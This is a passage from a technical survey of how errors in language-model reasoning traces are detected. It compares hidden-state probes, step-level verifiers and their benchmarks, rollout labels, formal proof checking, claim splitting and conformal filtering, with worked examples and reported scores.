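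*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports more hopeful results. With Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four. A probe trained on an unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on these types, well below guessing. Reversing that score would give 0.72, so the probe's direction was relevant but had the wrong sign. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. General directions therefore seem to exist, but training on one narrow dataset may not find them.

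This fits the asymmetry that Obeso and colleagues found between short and long text, and it supports using varied training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends always testing a detector on a dataset that wasn't used to train or tune it, and comparing it with a naive classifier. ARS and REDE both did well when the researchers applied a projection learned on one dataset to another, but the gain was sometimes small. A projection that ARS learned on GSM8K gave an AUROC of 0.88 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary probe trained on TriviaQA.

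### Truth, difficulty or style

A probe can score well by detecting how hard a question is, even if it detects nothing about the reasoning. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem ten times and gets nine right, then attempts a hard one ten times and gets one right. The probe gives every attempt at the hard problem the same high score and every attempt at the easy one the same low score. Pairing each of the ten wrong answers with each of the ten right ones gives 100 pairs. The probe ranks 81 pairs correctly and one incorrectly, and the other 18 are ties because both attempts are at the same problem. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although the probe can't distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem.

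Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as a formula:

AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems,

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18. In the usual design, with one answer per question, λ is 0, so the AUROC measures only how well the detector compares different questions.

Bulut tested this on 128 maths problems, with 256 traces for each from a distilled DeepSeek model. Joey David had earlier reported an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe that reads only the first four tokens of a trace, and Bulut's reconstruction reached 0.849. The score dropped to 0.496 when Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers. On the data that produced the 0.849, Bulut got 0.981 without reading the traces, by rating each attempt by how often the model's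 other attempts at that problem succeeded.

On a larger public collection of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 outputs, the same kind of rating reached 0.873, which is within the range researchers have reported for probes on reasoning models. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) confirms that difficulty is partly readable from hidden states. On programming problems, linear probes explained at most 22% to 37% of the variation in difficulty, depending on the reasoning model. Kossen and colleagues suspected that a probe in one of their results did well through a related shortcut, simply recognising yes-or-no questions.

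Bulut's within-problem test covered only the first 512 tokens, and a trace may go wrong after that point. The test found a weak signal about individual attempts, mostly in three problems. Probes on intermediate answers or finished traces may detect much more. Bulut predicts that Zhang and colleagues' scores would shrink under the same control, but nobody has reported that test. The ARS and REDE experiments mostly used one answer per question, so their gains could also come partly from estimating question difficulty better. Better difficulty estimates would still help in deciding which answers to withhold, but not in judging whether a particular trace is sound.

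Probes may also be picking up on the style of the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had solved hard maths problems. They compared it with a classifier that used only eleven text features, such as the number and length of sentences and the frequency of backtracking. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, while the text classifier reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful improvement.

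A probe can also find a signal of correctness that the model doesn't use. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters to play a game of combining six numbers to reach a target, backtracking from dead ends. Linear probes predicted whether its final answer would be right, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the trace. But when the researchers pushed the hidden states along the directions they had found, none consistently improved the model's play. A detector can still use a direction that only correlates with right answers, but it is more likely to fail when the questions change.

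### Finding the step that went wrong

Subhnil and colleagues also tested whether probes could locate the point of failure. They cut wrong traces at many steps and had the model continue several times from each cut. They marked a step as making the trace unrecoverable if continuations sometimes reached the right answer up to that step and almost never did afterwards. This step is different from the first false claim, which the model might still have corrected.

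The probe trained on final answers was least reliable on wrong traces that a single step had made unrecoverable, which is where a step-level detector would be most useful. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rated 81% of these traces as probably correct, compared with 47% of the wrong traces that the model could still have rescued. Another probe, trained on how often the continuations succeeded, ranked the two groups in the opposite order. The failures a probe flags therefore depend heavily on how it is trained.

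The researchers next trained a probe specifically to pick out the decisive step in the smaller model's traces. They compared it with a rule that ignores content and always guesses a step at a fixed fraction of the trace's length. The rule is hard to beat because the decisive step typically comes about 70% of the way through. The probe didn't beat it in any of ten runs. An average of five probes beat the rule, but only with one of two training settings.

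Better probes may still succeed. For about half the traces, the hidden state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier one. The labels are also noisy because they rely on only 4 to 16 continuations per cut. Searching for the decisive step with continuations instead of a probe came within two steps of it in 80% of cases, though this is partly because the same continuations were used to define which step was decisive. The search examined an average of 6.6 cuts per trace with at least four continuations at each, so diagnosing one wrong answer took more than 26 continuations on average.

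## Checking steps with verifiers

Probes struggled to find the step where a trace went wrong, and a probe's score comes without an explanation. Verifiers read the trace as text, so many can name a faulty step and explain the fault, which lets a person check the verdict. There are four main kinds:

- Look-up verifiers, such as SAFE and FActScore, search for evidence about each claim.
- Prompted judges, also called critic models, are general language models with instructions to find errors in a trace.
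- Outcome verifiers learn from whole solutions, each with a single label for its final answer.
- Process reward models learn from labelled steps and give every step a score.

Look-up verifiers suit claims that mean the same thing wherever they appear. A search can settle whether Alan Turing was born in 1912, but not whether "therefore n is even" is true, because the trace defines n and the step is right only if earlier steps support it. A search might find the theorem that n is even whenever n² is even, but it can't establish that n² is even in this problem.

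Even for ordinary facts, a poor search can make a verifier less accurate than having no evidence at all. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 checked the same 63 claims with 81.0% accuracy when given no evidence, 87.3% when given the correct evidence and 38.1% when given evidence from a simple keyword search.

Outcome verifiers can score a trace after every step, but they are trained on final answers, without labels for which steps are wrong. In two case studies in *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), such scores were volatile and poorly reflected whether steps were correct. The method in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* is also trained on final answers, but it aims to make the predicted chance of error rise at the first wrong step. Its main version doesn't cover reasoning that backtracks.

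### Where step labels come from

Labeling steps by hand is slow. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports over 500 hours of human work on 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step. Experts also disagree. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave each solution to three annotators and brought in up to two more if the three disagreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed.

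Rollouts are the usual way to label steps automatically. A model continues the solution several times from the end of a step, and the step's label depends on how many continuations reach the known answer. Math-Shepherd, an early process reward model, was trained on these labels.

A stronger model can also supply the labels, as o1-preview did for Mukherjee and colleagues. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-6-Astra to locate errors, and a second model, gpt-6.1-sol, confirmed 42 of 48 sampled locations. The two models are related, so they may make the same mistakes. *ReasoningLens* (2026) has GPT-5.4 insert errors into clean traces, so the error locations are known from the start.

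### How rollouts mislabel a bad step

*SCAN* (2025) assigns rollout labels by counting a step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. Suppose a model continues the pencil trace eight times from the end of step 3, which contains the error 36 × 2 = 62. Seven continuations end at 272. The eighth corrects the error and reaches the right answer, 282, so the rule labels step 3 as correct.

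If each continuation has a 10% chance of recovering, the chance that at least one of eight recovers is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. With sixteen continuations, it is 81%. This rule accepts more bad steps when the model is better at recovering from mistakes.

The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If a model can finish from a correct step only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail 66% of the time, and the rule labels the step as wrong. Sampling more continuations makes this error rarer but makes the rule more likely to label a wrong step as correct. As *SCAN* explains, the labels measure whether the model that writes the continuations can reach the answer, not whether the step is correct.

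A continuation can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Zheng and colleagues' annotators found errors in 3.5% of solutions with right final answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Rollout labels are therefore probably least reliable on the hardest problems.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) repairs some of these labels by having a language model read each successful continuation. If a later step corrects the step being tested, the continuation counts as a failure. In the pencil example, this would change the result for step 3 from one success in eight to none. Reading all those continuations takes a lot of computation. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) found that steps labelled correct because of very few successes behave like mislabelled wrong steps in training,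 which suggests that leaving them out would be a repair that needs less computation.

### ProcessBench: short solutions

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to maths problems, written by twelve Qwen and Llama models. A verifier has to name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Its score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which it names the right step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it passes. A verifier that passes everything has b = 100% and a = 0, so it scores 0. Later papers call this measure balanced F1, because the usual F1 combines precision and recall instead.

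In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 across the four problem sets, compared with 71.5 for the open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and 61.9 for GPT-4o. A process reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, scored 56.5, and Math-Shepherd scored 31.5.

That gap seems to favour human labels, but the two models also differ in other ways. A process reward model from Skywork is a closer comparison because it also builds on Qwen2.5-Math. It scored slightly higher than the PRM800K model on the easy problems in GSM8K (70.8 against 68.2) but much lower on the hard ones in Omni-MATH (21.0 against 44.3), so a good score on easy problems did not predict a good score on hard ones.

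The solutions are far shorter than modern reasoning traces. They average five to nine steps, depending on the problem set, and fewer than one in ten has 15 or more.

### DeltaBench: long traces with reflection

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, built DeltaBench from 1,236 traces produced by three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. The traces cover maths, programming, science and general reasoning, and average 4,418 tokens. The researchers grouped the steps into sections, about 16 per trace. Annotators then marked which sections contained errors and whether each reflection was useful, and they judged about two-thirds of the reflections not useful.

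A verifier has to find every faulty section in a trace. It is scored by standard F1, calculated for each trace and then averaged. The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 40.8, with 57% recall and 37% precision. The best process reward model scored 29.2.

The judges' scores were markedly lower on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000. Process reward models had lower scores overall, but their scores varied less with trace length. He and colleagues attribute this stability to the models scoring sections one after another instead of processing the whole trace at once.

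One likely reason for the judges' decline is that a step may depend on premises stated much earlier. Suppose step 190 of a trace includes the remark that n "could be −2" and then divides by n + 2. To judge that step, a verifier has to check whether an earlier step ruled out negative numbers and whether the model later withdrew that restriction, and the relevant sentence may be one among thousands. *LongReasonArena* (2025) found a similar weakness in problem solving, where QwQ sometimes failed to recall its own earlier conclusions during long reasoning.

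Scores also depend on the type of error and on which model wrote the trace. DeepSeek-V3 scored 36 on calculation errors but 23 on strategy errors. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models, so a model may be a poor checker of its own work.

### Hard2Verify: hard proofs

Hard2Verify tests verifiers on hard problems more than on long solutions. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. The solutions are finished, exam-style answers of about nine steps each, not the models' private reasoning. Annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as wrong, under a strict rule that also counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error or makes a claim without enough justification.

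GPT-5 had a balanced F1 of 85.8 for judging individual steps and 89.5 for judging whole solutions, but only 69.7 for identifying the first wrong step. The strict rule helps explain the difference, because a judge that flags a mistake two steps late has missed the first error but can still be right about all the inherited errors that follow. GPT-5's first-error score rose to 75.7 when the researchers had it judge every step and took the earliest one it rejected.

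Weaker verifiers accepted nearly every step. At finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5.

### Where newer models stand

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published scores for newer models in their work on Reasoning Jury. They used a longer prompt that asks models to list specific defects and their severity. The table gives balanced F1 for judging steps on Hard2Verify with the original prompt and the longer one.

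| Judge | Original prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 69.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 71.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 73.7 |

Gemini probably didn't become 14 points worse between versions. The longer prompt includes an instruction to leave out vague criticisms, which may lead some judges to report too little. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, was right about 82% of the steps it flagged but found only 62% of the wrong ones. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) also found that the wording matters a great deal. One step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%. It is therefore hard to trust rankings of judges that use different prompts.

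Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.4 on DeltaBench by the benchmark's own measure, only slightly above GPT-4 Turbo's score of 40.8 from early 2025. Although Opus 4.6 was a much more capable model, it still had difficulty with long traces that contain reflection.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 888 model-written proofs in university-level mathematics. Experts examined each proof to the end and distinguished fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, such as slips in notation. GPT-5.5 scored 76.0 for deciding whether proofs were valid, but 64.9 when its explanation also had to match the experts' analysis. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best score on this stricter measure, 65.1.

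Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was stricter, and when it rejected valid proofs, it nearly always did so over objections that Kong and colleagues considered excessive. These figures probably overstate how often judges fail on ordinary proofs, because the researchers selected proofs on which another verifier gave inconsistent verdicts.

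More recent models have done much better on a different kind of test. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) gives a verifier explicit criteria and has it gather evidence on whether an AI agent met them. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, the system reached F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.95 on 2,586 criteria, and did about as well on the 411 that concerned the agent's process. Using GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $298, or 12 cents per criterion. But checking a stated criterion is easier than searching a trace for any mistake, so we can't infer from these scores how well the same models would do on DeltaBench or Hard2Verify.

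### Long traces and late errors

Studies of AI agents, whose records mix reasoning with actions, give the clearest figures on how length affects accuracy. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), judges' accuracy on the longest quarter of records was 4 to 13 points lower for individual steps and 11 to 22 points lower for finding the first error.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and also found that errors were harder to locate in longer records. On software engineering tasks, two large open-weight models named the exact step only 18% and 19% of the time. Deciding whether a record contained any error was far easier, and length didn't affect it in the same way. Judges reached an F1 of about 88% on computer-use records and 70% on software engineering records of similar length.

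Rejecting a long trace may therefore be easier than locating the error in it. A judge can detect that the conclusion contradicts the question without identifying which of 200 steps caused the problem.

There is less evidence about how often verifiers find early errors compared with late ones. In ProcessBench, many first errors fall within the opening few steps, while wrong steps in Hard2Verify cluster in the middle of solutions. But these figures don't measure how often verifiers find the errors. To separate the effect of position from that of length, researchers would need to compare early and late errors in traces of equal length.

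### Giving each step its premises

Mukherjee and colleagues tried to make judging easier by removing everything a step doesn't depend on. Their method has three stages:

1. A language model reads the solution so far and lists the premises of each step.
2. It checks the step on its own for mathematical errors, then checks whether the step follows from its premises.
3. A program follows the links between steps and marks a valid step as an inherited error if any of its premises is wrong.

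In the pencil trace, step 7 should link to the correction in step 6 and pass. If the model linked it to step 3 instead, the method would reject a correct recovery.

The table shows the percentage of steps that two judges classified correctly in wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. Native errors are fresh mistakes.

| Judge and context | Correct steps | Native errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
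| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 97 | 61 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 89 | 75 | 58 |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 96 | 48 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94 | 55 | 45 |

The largest gain is on inherited errors. Part of this gain is automatic, because the judge now only has to find the original mistake and the links that lead from it, rather than recognise the inherited errors themselves.

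Mukherjee and colleagues report an overall improvement of 6 to 16 points in their abstract, but their detailed results vary more. GPT-4o gained 11 points on GSM8K and 4 on Orca-Math. Llama 3.1 8B lost 5 points on MATH, where its accuracy on correct solutions fell from 91% to 51%.

False alarms would be a serious problem in long traces. If GPT-4o misjudged 6% of correct steps, it would flag about 12 in a sound trace of 200 steps. A false alarm on an early step could also spread to every step that depends on it. This experiment used short solutions, so it is weak evidence of how well a model would find a premise 150 steps back.

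Finding the premises would also take a lot of compute. The traces that Wang and colleagues analysed averaged about 85 tokens per step. At that length, rereading all the earlier steps for each step of a 200-step trace would take about 1.7 million tokens. The researchers also tried asking about every pair of steps separately, which would take 19,900 calls for a trace of that length. On GSM8K, that version was less precise and used more compute.

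### Letting the verifier reason

A judge can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Pandit and colleagues measured the benefit by running the same models at different levels of reasoning effort. When effort was raised from low to high, gpt-oss-120b's balanced F1 for judging steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6, and gpt-oss-20b's rose from 59.7 to 70.9.

A model that is good at solving problems isn't necessarily good at checking long traces. On DeltaBench, the early reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 scored 27.0 and 28.4, both below GPT-4o-mini's 37.8.

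A majority vote over several quick verdicts is not as good as one careful verdict. For gpt-oss-20b, a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort judgements was barely better than a single low-effort judgement. Wang and colleagues also found that majority voting worked badly, because judges rarely flagged exactly the same steps. They got most of the benefit of using several judges by counting a step as wrong if any judge flagged it.

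Reasoning Jury has the judges discuss their findings instead. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b reached 82.3 on Hard2Verify, 13 points above the best single copy. Checking all 200 solutions took about 2,200 model calls but cost $12.35, compared with $79.13 for one pass by Claude Opus 4.6, because the smaller model is much cheaper per token. The discussion would still make checking slower.

Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. They ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if every run did. Compared with a single run, this method rejected more of the invalid proofs (85%, up from 77%) but accepted slightly fewer of the valid ones (79%, down from 81%). The full system scored 82.1, against 70.6 for GPT-5.5, although the test had only 94 proofs. Current judges miss real errors more often than they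 invent them, so it makes sense to give one well-founded objection more weight than several approvals.

The explanations can also help repair an answer. Wang and colleagues ran a jury on 1,920 traces by nemotron-3-super, and the jury flagged 372 of the 384 with wrong answers. The model then tried each flagged problem again. It got 71.2% right when it received only the locations of the defects, and 76.2% when it also received their descriptions and severity. Repairing answers this way requires another full attempt at each flagged problem, including the 505 that the model had originally answered correctly.

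### Formal proof checking

A proof assistant such as Lean can check some steps with much greater certainty. A model first translates the step and its premises into a formal language, so "n² is even, therefore n is even" becomes a precise statement about whole numbers. The model then looks for a proof, and the proof assistant checks every inference in it. An accepted proof leaves no doubt about the formal statement.

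The formal statement may still not mean the same as the original step. If a translator accidentally includes the conclusion among the assumptions, the checker will accept the result however bad the original reasoning was. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests for changes of meaning using 12,784 steps from error-free ProcessBench solutions, each translated together with its premises.

A failed proof search is also ambiguous, since the step may be false or the prover may be too weak. In *FormalProofBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 led the models tested but proved only 33.5% of graduate-level problems, at an average of $1.34 and 67 minutes per problem. Those models are now old, so the success rate is out of date, but a better prover makes the ambiguity rarer without eliminating it. A system can reduce it further by also trying to prove that the step is false. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses formal results as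 evidence for locating the first error in a proof written in ordinary language.

Much of a reasoning trace can't be formalised. Lean can show that 36 × 2 is not 62, but it can't show which document RFC 3866 replaced, so a verifier has to look that up.

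## Splitting a trace into claims that can be checked

A verifier can look up a statement only if it makes sense on its own, so running text first has to become a list of separate claims. The best-known methods for this are FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 and tested on biographies, and SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. They follow roughly the same steps:

1. Split the text. A language model breaks it into short claims, so "He was born in London in 1912" gives one claim about the place and one about the year.
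2. Make each claim stand alone. "He was born in 1912" becomes "Alan Turing was born in 1912". SAFE has a separate step for this.
3. Retrieve evidence. FActScore takes passages from Wikipedia, while SAFE runs Google searches.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. Average the verdicts. If the evidence supports nine claims out of twelve, the text scores 0.75.

### What goes wrong with reasoning

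Biographies suit this procedure because nearly every sentence states a fact, but much of a reasoning trace doesn't. Suppose a problem says that x is a whole number greater than 3 and that x² = 6x − 8, and asks for x. A model might write:

1. Suppose x is odd.
2. Then x² is odd but 6x − 8 is even, so this case is impossible.
3. Can I factor it instead?
4. Try (x − 1)(x − 8) = 0, so x is 1 or 8.
5. No, the middle term is wrong.
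6. It factors as (x − 2)(x − 4) = 0, so x is 2 or 4.
7. 4 is even, so x = 4.

The answer is right, but the inference in step 7 is invalid, because 2 is even too. The correct reason for choosing 4 is that x is greater than 3. A simple splitter might produce these ten claims, which a judge then checks against the problem:

| Claim | Verdict | What the split lost |
|---|---|---|
| x is odd | false | the model only supposed this |
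| x² is odd | false | this holds only if x is odd |
| 6x − 8 is even | true | – |
| This case is impossible | unclear | which case |
| x is 1 or 8 | false | the model abandoned this attempt |
| The middle term is wrong | unclear | which expression |
| It factors as (x − 2)(x − 4) | unclear | what "it" is |
| x is 2 or 4 | true | – |
| 4 is even | true | – |
| x = 4 | true | the faulty "so" |

The trace scores 0.4, but both claims from step 7 pass. The question in step 3 contains no claim, though a splitter might still turn it into one, such as "the equation can be factored".

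A better splitter could write "if x is odd, then x² is odd", skip the question and mark step 4 as withdrawn. To catch the mistake in step 7, it would have to write the inference as a claim: "from 'x is 2 or 4' and '4 is even', it follows that x = 4". A web search won't show that this claim is false. Claims written this way also get longer as a trace goes on, because a step deep in a proof may need a dozen definitions and assumptions to make sense on its own, and leaving out any of them can change its meaning.

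### Whether finer splitting helps

Even for ordinary factual text, splitting doesn't reliably make checking more accurate. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared three splitting prompts. FActScore's is designed to produce the smallest possible facts, VeriScore's is designed to produce claims that can be verified, and WiCE's usually produces a number of claims between the two. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and two models trained to compare claims with evidence, AlignScore and MiniCheck. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on supported and on unsupported texts, so guessing would score about 50.

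| Texts and judge | No splitting | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

On the Wikipedia claims, FActScore's splits raised the weak judge's score by 2 points and lowered the strong one's by 9. Hu and colleagues also report that splitting raised MiniCheck's F1 on the ChatGPT answers from 48 to about 68. But its balanced accuracy hardly changed, so MiniCheck was probably just accepting more answers.

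Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Short claims are easier to judge, but each one needs its own search, and the split can introduce errors too:

accuracy without splitting = A(long) × (1 − e)

accuracy with splitting = A(short) × (1 − S) × (1 − E)

A is the judge's accuracy on claims of a given length, e is the chance that one search misleads it, E is the same risk accumulated over all the searches, and S is the chance of a harmful split. If e and S are both 5% and a text yields four claims, E is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. Splitting then lowers the overall accuracy of a strong judge from 76% to 70%, assuming it is 80% accurate on long claims and 90% on short ones. A weak judge that is 60% accurate on long claims and 85% on short ones improves from 57% to 66%. Hu and colleagues didn't measure the error terms, so the formula is an untested explanation of their results.

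To test how the best number of claims depends on text length, they told GPT-4o exactly how many claims to produce from texts of one to nine sentences. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. Long texts benefit from some splitting, but splitting them as finely as possible can erase the gain.

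Other studies also give mixed results. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced that judge, found almost no change for GPT-4 and no consistent benefit for specialised models, although splitting multiplied the cost by two to four. For claims about numbers, *QuanTemp* (2024) reported that splitting improved macro F1 by 31.6%. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made verification worse, because some sub-questions concerned side issues and diverted the model's reasoning. That system also sampled several lines of reasoning per claim, which already covered the aspects that splitting was meant to bring out.

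How much splitting helps depends on the evidence supplied with each claim. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by 0.06 when each smaller claim came with its own matching evidence. Repeating the same evidence for every claim barely changed F1 on that dataset, and on another, noisy sub-claims lowered macro F1 by 0.07. The best way to split also depends on the judge. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), Lu, Ziems and colleagues found that FActScore's prompt didn't produce the kind of claims one judge handled best, then trained a small model to adjust the split to the judge.

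These studies split news, encyclopedia text, political statements and chatbot answers, not reasoning traces. A claim in those texts rarely depends on a supposition made 50 sentences earlier, so bad splits probably do more harm in traces.

### Separating splitting errors from judging errors

A wrong verdict can come from a bad split, poor evidence or a bad judgement. The simplest way to check whether the split is at fault is to repair it, run the same judge again and compare the verdicts.

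Hu and colleagues identified four kinds of splitting error: omitting context or logical links, vague wording, needless fragmentation and changes of meaning. FActScore's prompt mostly produced fragments, while VeriScore's tended to omit context. The researchers then had a language model find and fix these errors before GPT-4o-mini judged the claims. On the ChatGPT answers, balanced accuracy was 65.3 without splitting, 57.9 with FActScore's prompt and 67.0 after the repair. The judge was the same in each case, so its weakness can't explain the loss from splitting. On a set of political claims, the same repair added only half a point. Repairing a claim also changes the search results, so part of these gains may come from better evidence.

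*VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, is more reassuring. The researchers examined 120 passages by hand and found splitting problems in 11, mostly minor. Correcting those splits changed the scores of the affected passages by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 across all 120. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sorted a system's mistakes by cause and found that better splitting still left errors from retrieval and judging. A recurring splitting error was leaving a compound claim whole, so that evidence for one part seemed to support all of it.

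Splitting can also begin with the conclusion instead of the text of the trace. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) start from the claim that an AI agent completed its task and ask what must be true for that claim to hold. For a bug fix, the claims might be that the reported bug is gone and that the agent introduced no new ones. A language model then attaches evidence from the agent's record to each claim, including notes that something remains unverified. Because the claims come from the task, suppositions and abandoned attempts don't have to become claims.

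On three agent benchmarks, this method gave better calibrated confidence than asking a model for one overall judgement. King and colleagues attribute the gain to scoring the claims separately and combining the scores, rather than to the graph alone. The best-performing version cost 4 to 7 cents per estimate. The method is less suited to finding a bad inference like step 7, because a list of requirements for the right answer may not include every step the model took.

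### Conformal factuality

Once each claim has a score, a system can delete the doubtful ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose a cutoff that meets an error target. Their method adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets thresholds using held-out data. For a target of at most 20% of answers with any false claim, it works like this:

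1. GPT-4 answers a set of held-out questions and splits each answer into claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score. The best-performing version generates five more answers and counts how many contain the claim, with GPT-4's stated confidence as a tie-breaker.
3. People label every claim true or false.
4. For each answer, the researchers find the highest score of any false claim. Deleting everything up to that score would leave only true claims.
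5. They sort these scores and choose a cutoff high enough for 80% of the answers, with a small correction for the size of the sample.
6. For a new answer, the system deletes every claim that scores no higher than the cutoff and merges the rest.

Suppose nine held-out answers need cutoffs of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.90. With n answers and an error target of α, the rule picks the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest cutoff, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is the eighth, 0.60. We don't know what cutoff a new answer needs, but if its question comes from the same source as the other nine, that cutoff is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than 0.60.

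This reasoning requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new questions together would make no statistical difference, so a cutoff set on school algebra carries no guarantee for olympiad proofs. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, not for each answer. A system could meet any target by deleting every claim, so the method is useful only if the scores separate true claims from false ones.

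Mohri and Hashimoto tested it on 50 questions from each of three datasets. For biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from roughly a quarter to 80%, and about half the claims remained. On MATH, the share rose by about 15 points, and about 90% of the claims remained. But with so few labelled answers, the cutoff depended heavily on which ones the researchers used to set it. The share of answers without a false claim had a standard deviation of about 9 points, so a user who asked for 80% could easily have got 70%.

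### When deletion removes a premise

Mohri and Hashimoto assume that an answer is correct whenever each of its claims is correct on its own. That is reasonable for a biography, but a proof also needs its steps to support one another. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, illustrate the problem with the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational:

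1. Suppose √2 = p/q, where p and q are whole numbers with no common factor.
2. Then p² = 2q².
3. So p² is even.
4. So p is even, and p = 2k for some whole number k.
5. Then q² = 2k², so q is even too.
6. So p and q share the factor 2, which contradicts claim 1. Therefore √2 is irrational.

Suppose claim 2 appears in only two of five other samples, perhaps because the rest phrase it differently, while every other claim appears in four. Claim 2 then scores 0.4 and the others score 0.8, so a cutoff of 0.5 deletes only claim 2, even though it is correct. The shortened proof goes straight from √2 = p/q to "so p² is even" without the equation that justifies it, and claim 5 also loses a premise.

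### Deducibility graphs

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. A list of claims is coherently factual if each claim can be deduced from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. The background knowledge depends on the problem, since a proof that √2 is irrational can't assume that fact. The paper leaves "deduced" undefined, because a step obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild.

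Their method represents an answer as a deducibility graph, with an arrow from each claim to every claim that relies on it. In the proof above, claim 2 has arrows to claims 3 and 5. Filtering then has an extra step:

1. Give each claim a risk score, which is high if few other samples contain it.
2. For each possible threshold, keep the claims whose risk is no higher, then also remove any claim that has lost a direct or indirect premise.
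3. On held-out answers, find the threshold at which the remaining claims first stop being coherently factual.
4. Choose a threshold that meets the error target, much as in conformal factuality, and apply it to new answers.

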